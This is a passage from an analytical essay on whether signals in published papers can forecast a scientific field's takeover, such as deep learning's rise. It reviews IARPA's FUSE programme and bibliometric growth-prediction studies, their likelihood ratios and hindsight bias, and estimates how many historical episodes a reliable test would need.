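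The 5% score was right for hierarchical temporal memory, but deep learning had the same score on the same date. Deep networks had achieved more by then, including the Arabic handwriting wins and a slight lead on TIMIT, but not enough to pass a threshold. The two methods' scores diverged only in 2011, when deep learning started to win on several tasks and hierarchical temporal memory did not. The thresholds may be too high to detect a shift three years ahead.

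Hierarchical temporal memory is also an easy case, because people remember it as promoted more than tested. Spike-and-slab sparse coding would be a harder case, because it won a machine learning challenge in 2011 and still did not spread. A set of controls should include several hard cases like this.

### Published tests of similar indicators

Other researchers have tested early indicators on far more cases. The best-known programme was Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE), which the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran from 2011 to 2017. According to IARPA's summary, FUSE was based on the hypothesis that an emerging technology leaves discernible traces in published papers and patents. IARPA wanted software that could find those traces in English and Chinese texts and suggest technical terms for analysts to examine.

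Even defining success was difficult. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research*, recalled that the programme tried many measures and ran into trouble with small counts, arbitrary thresholds and future information leaking into the training data. Murdick had been FUSE's founding manager. After consulting potential users, the programme settled on a rule of thumb that at least a third of the terms on a system's list should become prominent, and that the list should include at least half of all the terms that became prominent.

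A single number, the critical success index, combines the two requirements. It divides correct forecasts by the sum of correct forecasts, false alarms and misses. If 100 terms become prominent and a system that just passes finds 50 of them, it misses 50 and also lists 100 wrong ones, so its index is

$$\frac{50}{50 + 100 + 50} = 25\%$$

Klavans and colleagues noted that this is slightly better than meteorologists usually do when forecasting extreme weather three days ahead. They did not give an overall score for FUSE itself.

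One IARPA-funded project does show what such systems could do. McKeown, Daume and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting the Impact of Scientific Concepts Using Full-Text Features*, used papers up to 2003 to predict how much the use of 5,923 scientific terms would grow by 2007. The best system's predictions correlated at 0.39 with the outcomes, which explains about 15% of the variation. It correctly predicted that the use of "microRNA" would rise. McKeown and colleagues reported correlations instead of hits and false alarms, so their result can't be converted into a likelihood ratio. They also drew the list of terms from papers published up to 2007, so the selection used information from the years being predicted.

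Klavans and colleagues ran a larger test of their own. They used citations to sort tens of millions of papers into about 100,000 research communities, each working on a narrow problem. A community had exceptional growth if its share of the world's papers rose by more than 8% a year over three years, counted from its previous peak if that came earlier. They ranked communities by

$$0.292\,s + 0.473\,v + 0.100\,r + 0.113\,j$$

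where $s$ is higher the more recently the community peaked, $v$ is higher when its papers are newer, $r$ measures whether it has begun to cite more recent work, and $j$ reflects its number of papers in leading journals. All four are on a common scale.

The hit rate is the share of growing communities that the method picked out, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other communities that it picked out. The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rates and ratios in the table are calculated from the published figures.

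| Test | Share that grew | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klavans and colleagues, computing, 2014 | 5.3% | 64.5% | 4.8% | 13.5 |
| Klavans and colleagues, computer vision and language, 2014 | 8.2% | 76.7% | 6.7% | 11.5 |
| Klavans and colleagues, politics, law and economics, 2014 | 3.5% | 29.7% | 4.3% | 6.8 |
| Khanbayov and Kurban, as Gracia reports it | 13.5% | 63% | 27% | 2.4 |

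Three neural network episodes could not support a ratio anywhere near as high as 13.5, but that figure is partly inflated. Klavans and colleagues chose the weights in their formula using data from 2013 and 2014, then tested it on 2014. They also set the number of forecasts at one and a half times the number of communities that actually grew, which no forecaster could know in advance. The field results leave out communities with fewer than 20 papers in the forecast year. With those included, the index for all fields together never reached 25%.

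The last row is the most sobering. Khanbayov and Kurban fixed four criteria using data from 2017 to 2021 and then applied them to 2023 to 2025, which makes theirs the only test in Gracia's survey that judged frozen criteria on later years. Its ratio of 2.4 is roughly what the best signals for the 2012 breakthrough would have. The tests differ in topics and definitions, so the drop from 13.5 to 2.4 isn't a clean measure of the effect of hindsight, but it is in the expected direction.

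Gracia, who works for a company that develops a detector of emerging medical topics, measured one part of that effect directly. He tested the detector on 120 places in past lists. Picking the best combination of methods after seeing the scores gave 88 successes, while the same procedure run blind gave 82. Choosing after the fact added only six successes in 120 places, but it could account for the whole result when there are only three episodes.

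His current detector scored 85, against 26.7 for random picks from the same candidates, which corresponds to a ratio of about 8. But Gracia already knew the answers when he developed it, and he has not published how it works. He has therefore sealed six sets of forecasts with time-stamped digital fingerprints, to be judged in 2029 and 2030. Klavans and colleagues also published an advance list of ten computing topics they expected to grow after 2018, including generative adversarial networks and convolutional networks. They promised to score the list once the 2021 data were in, but Gracia found no evidence that they had.

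All these tests predict growth in the number of papers, which is easier to predict than a takeover of the field. Gracia said that a mere fashion could satisfy his rule. Neural network research grew so quickly in the late 1980s that a FUSE-style system would very likely have flagged it in 1989. The prediction might well have been right by the system's own standard, since the boom went on for a while. McKeown and colleagues found that simple counts of authors, institutions and publications involved with a term predicted its growth quite well, but such counts could not distinguish 1989 from 2012.

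### How many episodes a firm estimate needs

The usual approximation for the uncertainty of a likelihood ratio works on its logarithm. With $n_1$ shifts and $n_0$ false dawns, and a signal that appears with probability $p_1$ before shifts and $p_0$ in false dawns, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p_1}{p_1 n_1} + \frac{1-p_0}{p_0 n_0}}$$

For a signal with a ratio of 2.7, $p_1$ is 2/3 and $p_0$ is 1/4. With one shift and two false dawns, the 95% range for the ratio is about 0.2 to 43. The approximation is poor with so few cases, but the range is clearly too wide to show whether the signal raises or lowers the odds.

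Ruling out a ratio of 1 would take about 14 shifts and 14 false dawns, and estimating the ratio to within a factor of two would take about 28 of each. Since shifts are rare, extra false dawns could make up for some of the missing shifts. For example, 8 shifts and 48 false dawns would give the same precision as 28 of each.

Testing whether the signals are independent would take many more episodes, because five signals can combine in 32 ways. *Data for "An Improved Practical Approach to Forecasting Exceptional Growth in Research"* (Boyack and Klavans, 2022) contains 81 indicators for 20,747 research communities, enough to study combinations. Neural networks have had perhaps four waves of enthusiasm since the 1950s, so nearly all of the 56 episodes would have to come from other technologies. For each episode, someone would have to define a takeover, a cut-off date and a comparable set of signals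 before looking up how it ended.
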